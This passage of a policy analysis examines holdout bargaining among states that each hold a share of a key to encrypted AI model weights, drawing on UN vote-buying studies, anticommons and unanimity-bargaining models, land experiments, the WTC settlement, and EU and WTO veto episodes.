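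*Foreign aid funnel?* checked whether the statistical method produced false positives. It reran a 2014 study by Vreeland and Dreher with the years in which countries sat on the council shuffled, then compared those results with the real one. The reanalysis "largely validates existing findings". None of this is direct proof that aid was traded for votes. In a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, Kuziemko said that the 2006 study had found no "smoking gun", only a pattern very consistent with vote buying. A spokesman for UNICEF, the UN agency whose aid rose most clearly, challenged the result.

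The studies make it plausible that governments will trade support on security questions for money, and that the price rises with the stakes. They are much weaker evidence about vetoes, because the United States appears to have paid for votes that it did not need to pass a resolution. Dreher and colleagues suggest that it did so because unanimous resolutions raise American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points, which gives every vote some value even when none is decisive. By contrast, once six founders have sent their key shares, a seventh adds nothing, except perhaps as a show of support.

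It is also unclear who starts the bargaining. A holdout asks for payment, but the United States may have offered it unprompted. *U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a thesis on the council's handling of the break-up of Yugoslavia, comes closer to describing holdout behaviour. It argues that weaker members learned to extract payment by not revealing how they would vote. It found no sign of vote buying through direct US aid, but some signs of it through international lenders. Payments to governments may also not benefit their populations. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) found that the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5% relative to comparable countries over their two years on the council and the two years after.

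States with vetoes are almost absent from these figures because the aid studies cover elected members. In one anecdote about a permanent member, China let the council authorise force against Iraq in November 1990, although it could have vetoed the resolution. Dreher and colleagues quote a US congressman who said that the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards. Even if the loan was a payment, we can't tell what fraction of V China received, because nobody knows what the resolution was worth to Washington. The United States cut aid to Yemen, an elected member without a veto, after it refused to support the same resolution.

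## Why many blocking rights cause delay and underuse

A payment to a pivotal key-holder moves money from one government to another, and the model still gets unlocked. Holdout bargaining does more harm when it drags on, or when the requester expects so much trouble that it never asks. Legal scholars call a resource an anticommons when it gets used too little because many parties can each block its use.

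### Empty shops and full kiosks

Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, developed the idea to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty after the end of communism while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. *Governing the Anticommons in Aggregate Litigation* (Rave, 2013) explains that the government had split the rights to sell a shop, lease it, occupy it, collect its revenue and decide its use among various public and private bodies, so no one had full ownership. Kiosks didn't need permission from all these bodies, but a shopkeeper had to win over every one of them, which Heller says can be "brutal and slow".

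The economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon turned this idea into a formal model in 2000. To apply it to a divided key, suppose that n states each hold a share, that every share is needed, and that each state charges a fixed fee each time somebody uses the AI model. The values of requests to use it are spread evenly from zero to $1 million. A request goes ahead only if it is worth more than all the fees combined.

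With fees measured in millions of dollars, let T be the total that the other states charge. A state that charges p then earns, on average per request:

p × (1 − T − p)

The bracket is the fraction of requests that still go ahead. The state earns most when p = (1 − T)/2. If all n states set their prices this way, each charges 1/(n + 1), so the total price is n/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1) of requests go ahead.

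| States whose shares are all needed | Total price | Requests that go ahead | Joint earnings per request received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| 2 | $667,000 | 33% | $222,000 |
| 6 | $857,000 | 14% | $122,000 |
| 9 | $900,000 | 10% | $90,000 |

Nine states therefore block 90% of requests and together earn little more than a third of what a single owner would. The requests that get through are the most valuable ones, so they still produce 19% of the value that free access would, compared with 75% under a single owner.

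The nine states would all do better by copying the single owner and charging $500,000 between them, or about $56,000 each. Each would then earn about $28,000 per request. But if one state raised its fee to $278,000 while the others kept theirs the same, it would earn $77,000. The share of requests going ahead would fall from 50% to 28%, and the other eight would each earn only about $15,000. Every state is tempted to do this, because it keeps all of its own fee increase and bears only part of the loss when higher fees drive requesters away.

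### How far this fits a divided key

The model fits best when the lock needs every share, or when absences leave just enough key-holders to open it. In a 6-of-9 lock with only six willing founders, it predicts that 14% of requests would go ahead. If a seventh founder is willing, the prediction no longer holds, because the requester can leave out whoever charges most.

Fixed fees are the least realistic assumption. Governments would negotiate over a release worth billions, and they could ask for less when the request was worth less. If bargaining cost nothing, one might expect from the Coase theorem that they would always find a division of the gains that beats leaving the weights locked. Economists usually illustrate the theorem with two parties, such as a factory and its neighbour. Major, King and Marian (2016), in *Anticommons, the Coase Theorem and the Problem of Bundling Inefficiency*,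 considered several neighbours who must all consent. They concluded that the outcome is inefficient even if everyone is rational and fully informed and negotiating is free. Other models of the same situation have efficient outcomes, so the result depends on how the parties bargain.

Standing fees seem more plausible for routine use. If a secure enclave needed fresh approval for every session, nobody would want to negotiate each one, so founders might instead set general terms, such as a charge or a quota of computing time. Nine quotas that each look modest could add up to a total that few users would accept.

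The model also leaves out what the key-holders themselves gain when the weights are used. Suppose each of nine founders gains $100,000 from every request that goes ahead, whoever makes it. Each founder's fee then falls from $100,000 to $90,000, and the fraction of requests that go ahead rises from 10% to 19%. The improvement is small because each founder counts its own $100,000 and ignores the $800,000 that the other eight would receive. A single owner who gained the full $900,000 would charge $50,000 and let 95% of requests through.

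### Demanding a minimum in advance

For a single large unlocking, delay is probably a bigger danger than underuse. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, explain how delay can arise even when everybody knows that waiting is wasteful. Their model has n parties dividing a prize, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each party announces the smallest portion of the prize that it will accept.
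2. Each announcement binds with a certain probability, independently of the others. If it fails to bind, the party is free to accept less.
3. Everyone sees which announcements are binding. Chance then picks one party to propose a division.
4. The proposal passes if at least q parties accept it, including the proposer. Otherwise the prize loses some of its value and a new round begins.

If a founder's parliament publicly set conditions for consent, that would be an announcement of this kind. Miettinen and Vanberg trace the tactic to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described negotiators stirring up public opinion at home so that they could not back down. Their recent example is the Turkish president's public stance on Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO. The announcement can fail to bind if events provide an excuse for dropping it. For instance, a new safety test might let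 a minister say the original condition no longer applies.

When all the parties must agree, it is always a stable outcome for each to demand everything except the little that the others could expect from waiting another round. At most one such demand can be met, so if two or more bind, there is no deal. No party gains by softening its demand. To make a deal possible alongside one other binding demand, it would have to accept only what it could expect from waiting anyway, and it would give up its chance of getting nearly everything.

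Moderate demands may also be unstable. Suppose three parties each demand a third. If one party's demand fails to bind, that party will accept less, and the proposer gets the amount it gives up. Another party can try to capture that amount by demanding more in advance. It gains the amount if at least one of the other two demands fails to bind and someone else is the proposer. It loses the same amount if both of the other demands bind, because then there is no deal. When each demand binds half the time, the chance of gaining is 50% and the chance of losing is 25%, so demanding more is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once demands bind more than 63% of the time.

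Miettinen and Vanberg's formulas show how quickly this gets worse as more parties have to agree. The middle three columns of the table below describe the outcome with the most aggressive demands, assuming each demand binds half the time and each round of delay reduces the remaining value by 10%.

| Parties that must all agree | Chance of a deal in each round | Average number of rounds | Value lost through delay | How often demands must bind before an immediate deal can be stable |
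|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 9% | 63% |
| 6 | 11% | 9 | 45% | 85% |
| 9 | 2% | 51 | 83% | 91% |

The row for six parties corresponds to a 6-of-9 lock with no slack in which the requester is one of the founders. Less aggressive outcomes may also exist and would waste less, but when demands bind only half the time, every stable outcome in the table's three cases involves some risk of delay. Demands that bind more often make an immediate deal possible because overbidding becomes riskier, but they also lengthen the wait if the parties settle into the aggressive pattern.

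When the rule requires anything less than unanimity, the delay disappears. Under an 8-of-9 rule, the proposer needs seven other votes and can ignore the party that demands most. A party whose demand would leave it out does better to ask for slightly less than one of its rivals. That rival then has the same reason to cut its own demand, and this continues until nobody demands more than they expect to get by waiting, so the first proposal passes. Miettinen and Vanberg therefore describe unanimity as uniquely inefficient. The gains may still be shared unfairly. With three parties and majority rule, the proposer keeps more than two-thirds and one of the others gets nothing.

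For a key lock, an all-but-one rule is weaker than the model suggests. In the model, every party is present and will agree for some price, so there is always one more possible vote than the rule requires. In an 8-of-9 lock, after a single lost share or principled refusal, all eight other parties must agree. The sharp change in the model comes from having at least one spare willing party when the request is made, which the written rule alone can't guarantee.

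Miettinen and Vanberg's model also assumes that all parties are equally patient and equally likely to make the next proposal, whereas a lock has one requester that wants the weights and may be in a hurry. Each demand in the model lasts only one round, but a condition set by a parliament could last for years. The model also treats all delay as waste. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that a looser voting rule may harm those who are outvoted, but they deliberately leave this harm out. If a founder stalls for a month because the AI model failed a safety test, the bargaining model would count the month as a loss even if the founder was right.

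Meeting more often might help. A party that demands too much is betting that someone else's commitment will collapse before the vote, which is unlikely when meetings are only a few days apart. An immediate deal can then always be stable, but the most aggressive outcome also remains possible, and under it the parties may wait almost forever. Meeting more often also helps only if governments can renew their commitments before every meeting, which would be difficult for commitments that took months of domestic politics to build.

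### Private reasons and secret offers

In that model everyone knows what a deal is worth to everyone else. Key-holders would know much less, and a founder could profit from seeming more reluctant than it is. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) studies a proposer who has two rounds to buy votes from two others, each of whom knows privately how well off it would be without a deal. If the proposer needs both votes, a voter can gain by voting no in the first round, because this suggests that it has good alternatives and must be offered more. A voter who says no when the proposer needs only one vote may be left out of the deal. Except in very restricted conditions, delay and failure are more likely under unanimity than under majority rule.

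Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) also tested the game in a laboratory. The game might end between rounds without a deal, so voting no tactically was risky. Players still did so when both votes were needed, and they reached agreement less often than when one vote was enough. Players' behaviour under majority rule did not fully match the theory, so the experiment supports the explanation of why unanimity causes delay more strongly than the explanation of why majority rule avoids it.

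Tactical refusals would make it even harder to tell a safety objection from a bargaining position. If founders regularly dropped safety objections in return for a better offer, the requester might start to treat real ones as opening bids.

The requester can also keep secrets, mainly about what it has offered others. *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2009) compares public and secret offers when a buyer needs every piece of a project and can walk away at any time. With public offers, one stable outcome is that the buyer offers a price of zero and all the sellers but one accept, because they can see that the buyer would leave if two or more refused. The last seller then asks for and gets about half the value, and the buyer keeps the rest.

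With secret offers, the negotiations break down and the buyer leaves in the first round. A buyer that has secretly made deals with most of the sellers no longer wants to leave, and a seller that can't see those deals has no reason to believe a threat to leave. A seller that thinks its piece is the last one missing wants about half the value, and a buyer can't pay that to three or more sellers. Public offers make an efficient deal possible but don't guarantee it, since Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta also found an outcome with public offers in which the buyer leaves immediately.

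A project could therefore require the requester to show all the founders every offer it makes. Publishing the founders' demands in the same way might be unwise, because a government that has stated its demand in public will find it harder to accept less. This is how Miettinen and Vanberg's announcements become binding.

### Experiments with land

Developers who need several adjoining plots face much the same problem as a requester at zero slack. Winn and McCarter (2016) reproduced this problem in the laboratory in *Who's Holding Out?*. They recruited 150 students and ran 45 negotiations under each of three sets of rules. In the basic version, two plots were useful to the buyer only together, and players knew only their own valuations. The buyer could make offers in up to five rounds, and each round that ended without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by five percentage points.

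The players lost 18% of the available value, most of it through delay. Buying both plots was worthwhile in 32 of the 45 negotiations, and the buyer succeeded in 23 of these. Winn and McCarter define holding out as turning down an offer above one's own valuation, and sellers did this in 23% of cases. Buyers were more often to blame, since 60% of their final offers were lower than what a buyer should, in theory, have offered in the first round. In four of the nine worthwhile purchases that failed, no seller had held out.

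In the second version, the buyer could give up on the two plots and buy a different one that was worth 80% as much. Holding out fell to 7% of cases and the loss of value to about 12%. Buyers also made better offers, although theory predicted they would offer less. Winn and McCarter think the buyers may have been less afraid of overpaying one seller and having too little left for the other. If the same is true of governments, a usable older model might make the requester less cautious, in addition to improving its bargaining position.

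The third version allowed the buyer to force a sale, and both sides could then spend money to influence the price. Sellers held out in only 4% of cases, which was not statistically different from the rate with a substitute plot. Yet the players lost 19% of the value, slightly more than in the basic version, because they spent heavily on influencing the price and some buyers forced sales on sellers who valued their land more than the buyer did. A power to force a founder to release its share would carry a similar risk if the founder had a serious objection.

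Two earlier experiments that Winn and McCarter review come close to testing a 2-of-3 lock. In one, by Cadigan and colleagues, the buyer needed two of three plots and had ten rounds to get them. All 64 groups succeeded, in an average of 1.85 rounds. In the other, by Parente and Winn, the buyer was a computer program that made a single set of offers, and it failed in only 6 of 768 cases. Across the earlier experiments that allowed several rounds of negotiation, failure rates averaged 9% and ranged from zero to 41%. Those figures may exaggerate the problem, because in most of the experiments sellers could earn something only by holding out for a high price.

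The results support the theory's main claim, that one spare seller makes holding out much less effective. They are weaker evidence about how long governments would take to agree. The students in Winn and McCarter's experiment earned about $16 from their decisions, and no seller had to answer to a parliament or expected to meet the same buyer again. Those conditions probably made it easier for sellers to give way.

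### The last 5% of the World Trade Center plaintiffs

A real case with much larger stakes came from the clean-up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 10,000 people who had worked in the ruins sued New York City and its contractors over illnesses and injuries. The city's insurer wanted to settle all the lawsuits together, but each worker had the right to refuse.

Under the agreement described in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re World Trade Center Disaster Site Litigation* (2014), the insurer would pay $625 million if at least 95% of the eligible plaintiffs signed, and nothing under the agreement if fewer did. Each further percentage point would add $12.5 million, nearly twice the average of about $6.6 million a point for the first 95%. A defendant has reasons to pay extra for full participation. As Rave points out, the people who stay out may have the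 strongest claims, and the few remaining cases can be disproportionately expensive to fight because fewer cases share the common costs.

The court extended the deadline twice, and WTC Captive Insurance Company's *Over 95% of Plaintiffs Accept World Trade Center Settlement* (2010) reported that 10,043 people had signed. Rave puts the proportion at 95.1%, barely over the threshold, and calculates that the plaintiffs left up to $87.5 million unclaimed. About $62 million of that depended on more plaintiffs signing, and the other $25 million depended on other conditions, chiefly how many new lawsuits followed.

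Rave treats the shortfall as an anticommons problem. That seems broadly right, since scattered rights were hard to collect, but there is little sign that people were holding out for more. In a 2015 order in the same case, the trial judge, Hellerstein, wrote that he had appointed a lawyer to contact 546 plaintiffs who had not responded. Of these, 421 never answered, 47 dropped their cases and 44 agreed to settle. Only 31, about 0.3% of all the plaintiffs, chose to go on suing, and Hellerstein does not give their reasons.

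The two sides then disputed for five years how to count the silent plaintiffs. Hellerstein dismissed their cases and removed them from the total, which raised the sign-up rate to 99.4% and the bonus to $55 million. The insurer objected that the agreement excluded from the total only people who had withdrawn voluntarily. The appeals court found the agreement unclear on this point and cancelled the order. In 2015 the two sides settled on a bonus of $30 million.

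Judge Hellerstein could at least try to solve the problem by reducing the number of people counted. No judge could do that for a 6-of-9 lock, because it needs six shares no matter how many founders fail to answer.

Organised groups can also hold out when the threshold is below 100%. Rave notes that under a 95% rule, any group with more than 5% of the plaintiffs can threaten to block the deal, and that a lawyer who referred many clients to the case could organise one. When BP settled claims from its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the parties used a sealed envelope to hide how many refusals would let BP withdraw, so that anyone trying to assemble a blocking group could not tell how large it had to be.

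Founders would know the size of the quorum, but a project could conceal how many shares had already arrived, so that no founder could be sure it was the last one needed. This would make a holdout's threat riskier, but it could also encourage founders who were not pivotal to try holding out. Concealment would also be hard to combine with public offers, since a founder that sees every offer and reply can count the shares.

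## What blocking states have gained under European Union unanimity

The Security Council studies mostly measure payments to countries whose votes were not needed. In the European Union, single governments have blocked decisions that required their consent and have sometimes said publicly what they wanted in return.

Most EU laws need only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Foreign policy (including sanctions), taxation, the seven-year budget and the admission of new members require unanimity. A government has to vote no to block a unanimous decision, because under the EU treaties an abstention does not prevent unanimity. In foreign policy, a government can also make a formal declaration when it abstains, which is called constructive abstention. It then need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision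 commits the Union. Constructive abstention stops a decision only if the states using it make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population.

An EU government that dislikes a decision but doesn't want a fight can abstain and let the others proceed. When unlocking a model requires every key-holder's share, a government that does nothing withholds a share the others need, so a reluctant government has to either help unlock the model or block it.

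### Hungary's frozen funds

In December 2022 Hungary was blocking a change to the EU budget rules that would let the budget guarantee an €18 billion loan to Ukraine, and a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large companies. It said it vetoed the first because it opposed joint borrowing, and the second because the tax would make its economy less competitive.

At the same time, the other governments were deciding what to do about Hungary's own EU money. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had recommended suspending €7.5 billion of regional funding because of corruption risks. It had also recommended approving Hungary's plan for €5.8 billion in pandemic recovery grants, on condition that Hungary first met 27 requirements, mainly on corruption and the courts. If the governments had not approved the plan by the end of the year, Hungary would have lost 70% of the grants.

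On 12 December the member states' ambassadors settled all four questions together. Hungary dropped both vetoes, the others approved its recovery plan, and the suspension fell to €6.3 billion. The official reason for the smaller suspension was that Hungary had carried out some of the promised reforms. But the Commission had reviewed those reforms a few days earlier, at the governments' request, and had kept its figure at €7.5 billion. A bargain is therefore the more convincing explanation for the €1.2 billion difference. There is weaker evidence that bargaining won approval of the recovery plan, because the Commission had already supported the plan and all its conditions remained.

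Hungary's position was weaker than the unanimity rule suggests because the other 26 governments had prepared a fallback plan to guarantee the loan from their national budgets. The fallback would have been slower and more awkward, but it meant that Hungary could hold up only the more convenient version of the loan.

In December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed both opening EU membership talks with Ukraine and giving it €50 billion over four years. On 13 December, the day before EU leaders met to decide, the Commission found that Hungary's court reforms met one of its funding conditions, which allowed Hungary to claim up to €10.2 billion. At the summit the next day, Orbán left the room at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks, but Orbán then blocked the €50 billion.

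The Commission said it released the funds because Hungary had changed its laws to strengthen the independence of its judges, and noted that it was keeping about €21 billion frozen on other grounds. Critics in the European Parliament called the release a payment for Orbán's cooperation. The Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024, arguing that Hungary had not met the conditions. The timing supports the critics but doesn't prove them right, since Hungary had reason to finish its reforms just before a summit at which it had something to offer. The evidence that the veto produced the money is weaker here than for the €1.2 billion in 2022, when the governments departed from the Commission's recommendation.

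If the €10.2 billion was a payment, the other leaders got only half of what they wanted for it. Orbán held up the aid until 1 February 2024 and asked for a yearly vote on it, which would have given him a new veto every year. The leaders offered a yearly debate instead, with a possible review after two years, and he accepted. The yearly vote would have been much like a secure enclave that needs fresh consent for each session. By refusing it, the other leaders limited the dispute to a single decision.

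Hungary's critics see these standoffs as deliberate. Euromaidan Press' *EU summit backs Ukraine's €90 billion loan and opens all accession clusters* describes a pattern since 2022 in which the Hungarian government manufactured crises to extract concessions.

### Slovakia's gas contract

In the summer of 2025 Slovakia held up the EU's 18th package of sanctions against Russia, mainly because it objected to a separate Commission proposal to end imports of Russian gas by the end of 2027. Slovakia had a supply contract with the Russian company Gazprom that ran until 2034, and its prime minister, Robert Fico, wanted an exemption. Because the gas plan needed only a qualified majority, Slovakia could not block it alone and instead used its veto over the sanctions as leverage.

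The Commission responded with a letter of assurances about gas supplies, prices and the legal risk of breaking the contract. Fico was not satisfied, but he said further blocking would harm Slovakia's interests, and the sanctions passed on 18 July. In January 2026 the member states adopted the gas ban, although Slovakia and Hungary voted against it. The veto almost certainly produced the letter, because the letter addressed Slovakia's stated demands, but it did not win the exemption, which was worth far more.

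A state could use the same tactic in the Forethought design. Suppose the United States outvotes Japan on how to allocate computing time. Japan cannot reverse that decision by voting, but if it later becomes pivotal to unlocking the weights, it can withhold its key share unless it gets a better allocation. A veto over one kind of decision can therefore give a state some influence over decisions that were meant to be made by majority vote.

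### Oil for a loan

The most open case of holdout bargaining came in 2026. EU leaders had agreed in December 2025 to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years. *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that Orbán endorsed the loan after securing an opt-out for Hungary. Because of the opt-out, consenting would have cost Hungary no money. Slovakia and the Czech Republic also stayed out, leaving 24 states to pay about €3 billion a year in interest.

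The loan required three legal acts. The one that needed unanimity was an amendment to the seven-year budget that would let it guarantee the loan (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Before the vote, a Russian strike on a pumping station in western Ukraine stopped Russian oil from flowing through the Druzhba pipeline to Hungary and Slovakia. Orbán accused Ukraine of deliberately keeping the pipeline shut. On 20 February, Hungarian officials said they would veto the loan unless the oil flowed again (Sinico, 2026, *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine*). Three days later Hungary blocked the amendment, with Slovakia's support. It also held up a 20th package of sanctions.

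Hungary's demand was unusual because only Ukraine, which had no vote, could meet it. Ukraine stood to gain more from the loan than any EU member and controlled the pipeline. A pivotal key-holder could similarly demand a concession from a state outside the project that was waiting for access to the model.

Michigan Public's *EU offers to pay Ukraine to fix oil pipeline* (2026) reports that on 17 March EU officials offered to pay for the repair "in a bid to persuade" Hungary to drop its veto. Ukraine accepted, but Orbán wanted oil rather than a promise of repairs. At a summit two days later he repeated the formula "first oil, then money", according to European Pravda's *EU leaders discuss €90bn for Ukraine with Orbán, criticise Zelenskyy* (2026). He called his demand legitimate, and some of those present criticised the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, for the way he had spoken about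 Orbán.

Most of the anger, though, was aimed at Orbán. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said that "a deal is a deal" and that nobody could blackmail the EU (Euronews, 2026). *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 19 March 2026* (Drachenberg, Papunen and Worum, 2026) records that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, accused Orbán of gross disloyalty. It also gives reasons to doubt that Hungary's energy supply depended on the outcome. Croatia's prime minister said that a pipeline from the Adriatic could fully meet both countries' needs, and the Hungarian oil company MOL had already ordered 13 tanker-loads by that route.

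Orbán was also fighting an election, and he made the pipeline a campaign theme. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, thought it unreasonable for the whole EU to wait because one country was voting, but he was confident that the loan would eventually go through. A holdout whose reward is political support at home is difficult to buy off, because settling early would end the dispute that brings it that support.

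In April Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar. Cyprus, then chairing the member states' meetings, put the loan back on the ambassadors' agenda. Zelenskyy then announced that the pipeline was ready, and oil began to flow on 22 April. Orbán's outgoing government lifted its veto. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2093* (2026) records that all the member states had voted in favour by 23 April. The EU also approved the sanctions.

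The veto almost certainly ended because the oil returned. OSW's *Oil for a loan* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, calls this the "direct reason". It is less clear how much the veto did to bring the oil back. OSW thinks the Ukrainian government was trying to use the damage to the pipeline to end Russian oil transit for good. It notes doubts about the scale of the damage and the pace of repairs, and Ukraine's refusal to let outside observers assess the site. On this reading, the veto worked because Ukraine could not afford to lose the loan and so restarted the pipeline.

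The election is another possible reason for the oil's return. OSW also argues that Ukraine's delay lost its purpose once Magyar had won and promised to keep importing Russian oil. Ukraine would have wanted good relations with the new government even without a veto. The veto probably brought the oil back sooner, but Hungary regained a supply it had been receiving until January, under a transit agreement that runs to the end of 2029. The evidence that the veto produced a gain is strongest for the offer of repair money, since the officials who made the offer stated its purpose.

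The standoff delayed the loan by two months, and the delay hurt mainly Ukraine. OSW estimates that without the loan Ukraine could have run short of money as early as June. Drachenberg and colleagues report that support from the International Monetary Fund was expected to ease the pressure only until mid-May. Hungary lost no loan money by waiting, but it went without Druzhba oil. Under Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient side would get most of the gains in such a dispute, and Ukraine did move first.

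Hungary's partners could bypass Hungary when they needed only a political statement. At the March summit, 25 of the 27 leaders endorsed a separate text supporting Ukraine, the sixth such text in a row. They could not do the same with a guarantee from the common budget. Encrypted AI model weights would be more like the guarantee, because the other states could not replace a missing key share with a statement.

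### What a veto is worth on average

These cases do not support the idea that a blocking state automatically gets half of what its consent is worth. In 2022 Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan and an EU-wide tax, and the clearest concession it received was a €1.2 billion reduction in a funding suspension, about 7% of the size of the loan. This percentage does not measure Hungary's share of V, because the size of a loan is not the same as the gain from making it, but it does suggest that the other governments were far from desperate.

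The gains may have been so modest because the other member states had a fallback in 2022, control funds that the blocking state wants, and expect to deal with it again for decades. Orbán could also threaten them with future vetoes. In March 2026, Euronews reported, he said he might block the next seven-year budget if it included aid for Ukraine, and boasted of having "a lot of cards in our hands". But each use of the veto also gave the others more reason to find ways round him.

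The four episodes are a poor sample for calculating an average. They became news because a government openly blocked something. Governments also settle disputes before anyone announces a veto, and some threats fail without attracting much attention. Omitting the early settlements would make vetoes look less profitable than they are, while omitting the failed threats would make them look more profitable.

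Statistical studies can't show what a veto adds by comparing members, because every member has the same veto under unanimity. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, compared members' budget receipts with their voting power and with their needs, such as poor regions and large farm sectors. They attributed at least 60% of the spending to voting power. But they measured power under majority voting, where some states have more of it than others. Their result makes it plausible that blocking power brings in money, though it doesn't show how much a veto is worth. Small states also had more votes per person than large ones, and they may have received more money per person for other reasons.

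A better test would be to check whether states that used to block decisions in a policy area received less after it moved from unanimity to majority voting. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because governments would probably ask for compensation before agreeing to the change.

### Attempts to limit the veto

On 1 September 2026, Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported a joint push by Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, that a culture of consensus must not prevent common action, "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength". Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* lists three proposals from their letter: more constructive abstention, no linking of foreign policy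 decisions to unrelated disputes, and a study of the treaty clauses that allow a switch to majority voting.

Constructive abstention helps a government that dislikes a decision but doesn't mind the others going ahead. A government holding out for concessions has no reason to use it, because abstaining lets the decision pass without them. Andrew Duff expected the Commission to recommend more abstention, but argues in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) that this would not be enough to keep the EU's institutions working as it takes in new members.

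The proposal on unrelated disputes targets holdouts more directly. It would clearly have covered Slovakia's use of sanctions to influence gas policy, and probably Hungary's demand for oil. But it would have been difficult to apply to Hungary in 2022, because Hungary had a policy objection ready for each veto and never needed to admit a link to its frozen funds. A custody treaty that banned this kind of linkage would have the same problem.

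Switching to majority voting would remove the single-state veto. The EU treaties already contain passerelle clauses, which allow this in some areas without a new treaty. For foreign policy, all the governments have to agree to the switch, and decisions with military or defence implications are excluded. A state that benefits from its veto can therefore block its removal, or ask for something in return for giving it up. The governments have sometimes avoided a veto by using a different legal basis, as they did for the freeze on Russian state assets in December 2025, but they can't do that for every decision. The founders of an AI project would find it easier to choose a lower quorum before they hand out the key shares than afterwards.

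The Commission published its own proposals on 6 October. It wants to use the passerelle clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and tax measures in energy policy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). It also suggested majority voting for the intermediate steps in membership talks. That change would be legally simpler because, as Nikolaos Tzifakis points out in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto*, the treaties don't require unanimity at those stages. The requirement comes from the negotiating framework that the EU adopts for each candidate.

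The Commission has long argued that unanimity will get harder as the EU grows, and it repeated this in a reply to the European Parliament (European Commission, 2026). That is true, but size alone may matter less than it seems. If each government independently lets a decision pass 98% of the time, all 27 do so 58% of the time, and all 35 members of a larger EU would do so 49% of the time. A single government that blocks decisions as a matter of policy reduces the chance of agreement far more than eight new members who behave like the average existing one.

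The Commission also proposed that future accession treaties allow the EU to suspend a new member's voting rights in the most serious cases of backsliding. Suspending a founder's vote in an AI project would not stop it from blocking the others, because it would still hold its share of the key.

Smaller states have a serious reason to defend unanimity. In EUalive's *CFSP*, the analyst Jan Muś argues that the veto gives them unusually strong protection. Without it, they would have to build coalitions and trade concessions, which richer states with larger diplomatic services do better. Muś accepts that more flexible voting is increasingly necessary, but expects it to make differences in political influence matter more. The argument applies with some force to the eight smaller founders in the Forethought design, whose key shares may be the only reason the United States listens to them.

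Sixteen members, including Italy and Poland, did not sign the September letter. A state that did not sign may not oppose the idea, but a single opponent is enough to block the use of a passerelle clause. EU diplomats thought national governments were unlikely to accept the Commission's plan, according to Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026).

EU leaders discussed enlargement and reform on 15 October. DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement 'proposals'* (2026) reported that they asked officials to work on proposals that member states and the Parliament had already put forward. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach in the leaders' conclusions. No switch to majority voting is known to have followed by early December 2026. The question may become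 less pressing for a while under Hungary's new government, since OSW expects Magyar to stop using the veto systematically as a bargaining tool. However, any future government that wants to use it that way still can.

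## What single members have done with World Trade Organization consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and any one of them can block most of its decisions. Its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement, has members decide by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. As Naidu explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), the treaty also provides for a vote when consensus fails, but in practice members don't hold one. Australia argues that only habit prevents them from voting. African, Caribbean and Pacific governments reply that three-quarters of a century of constant practice, which began under the WTO's predecessor, has made consensus the real rule. Some decisions have no fallback to a vote. For example, a plurilateral agreement, meaning one among only some of the members, can enter the WTO's rulebook "exclusively by consensus".

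The WTO treats a member that does nothing as consenting, unlike a key-holder, whose inaction amounts to a refusal. A government with no view, or with no staff to send, therefore cannot block a WTO decision by accident, and one that wants to block has to object in front of the others. But a single objection is still enough to block a decision. If each of the 166 members independently let a proposal pass 99% of the time, only 19% of proposals would get through.

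Counting silence as consent puts small delegations at a disadvantage, because a proposal they would have opposed can pass at a meeting they miss. In October 2026 several of them complained about too many meetings on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The General Council runs the WTO between its ministerial conferences.

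### India's price for a customs agreement

In December 2013, ministers meeting in Bali agreed on a package that included the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. Another part protected developing countries that buy food from farmers at government-set prices to build up public stocks. Such purchases can break WTO limits on farm subsidies, so the other members promised not to bring cases over them for the time being. The ministers aimed to agree on a permanent solution by their 11th conference, which took place in 2017.

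Members had until 31 July 2014 to add the customs agreement to the rulebook. Six days before the deadline, India asked them to postpone this until they had found the permanent solution on food stocks. *South Stymies North in Global Trade Talks* (Global Issues, 2014) reported that Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela also insisted on treating the whole package together. The US ambassador, Michael Punke, replied that the question was whether members would keep their commitments (*Statement by Ambassador Michael Punke at the World Trade Organization General Council*, 2014). The deadline passed without a decision.

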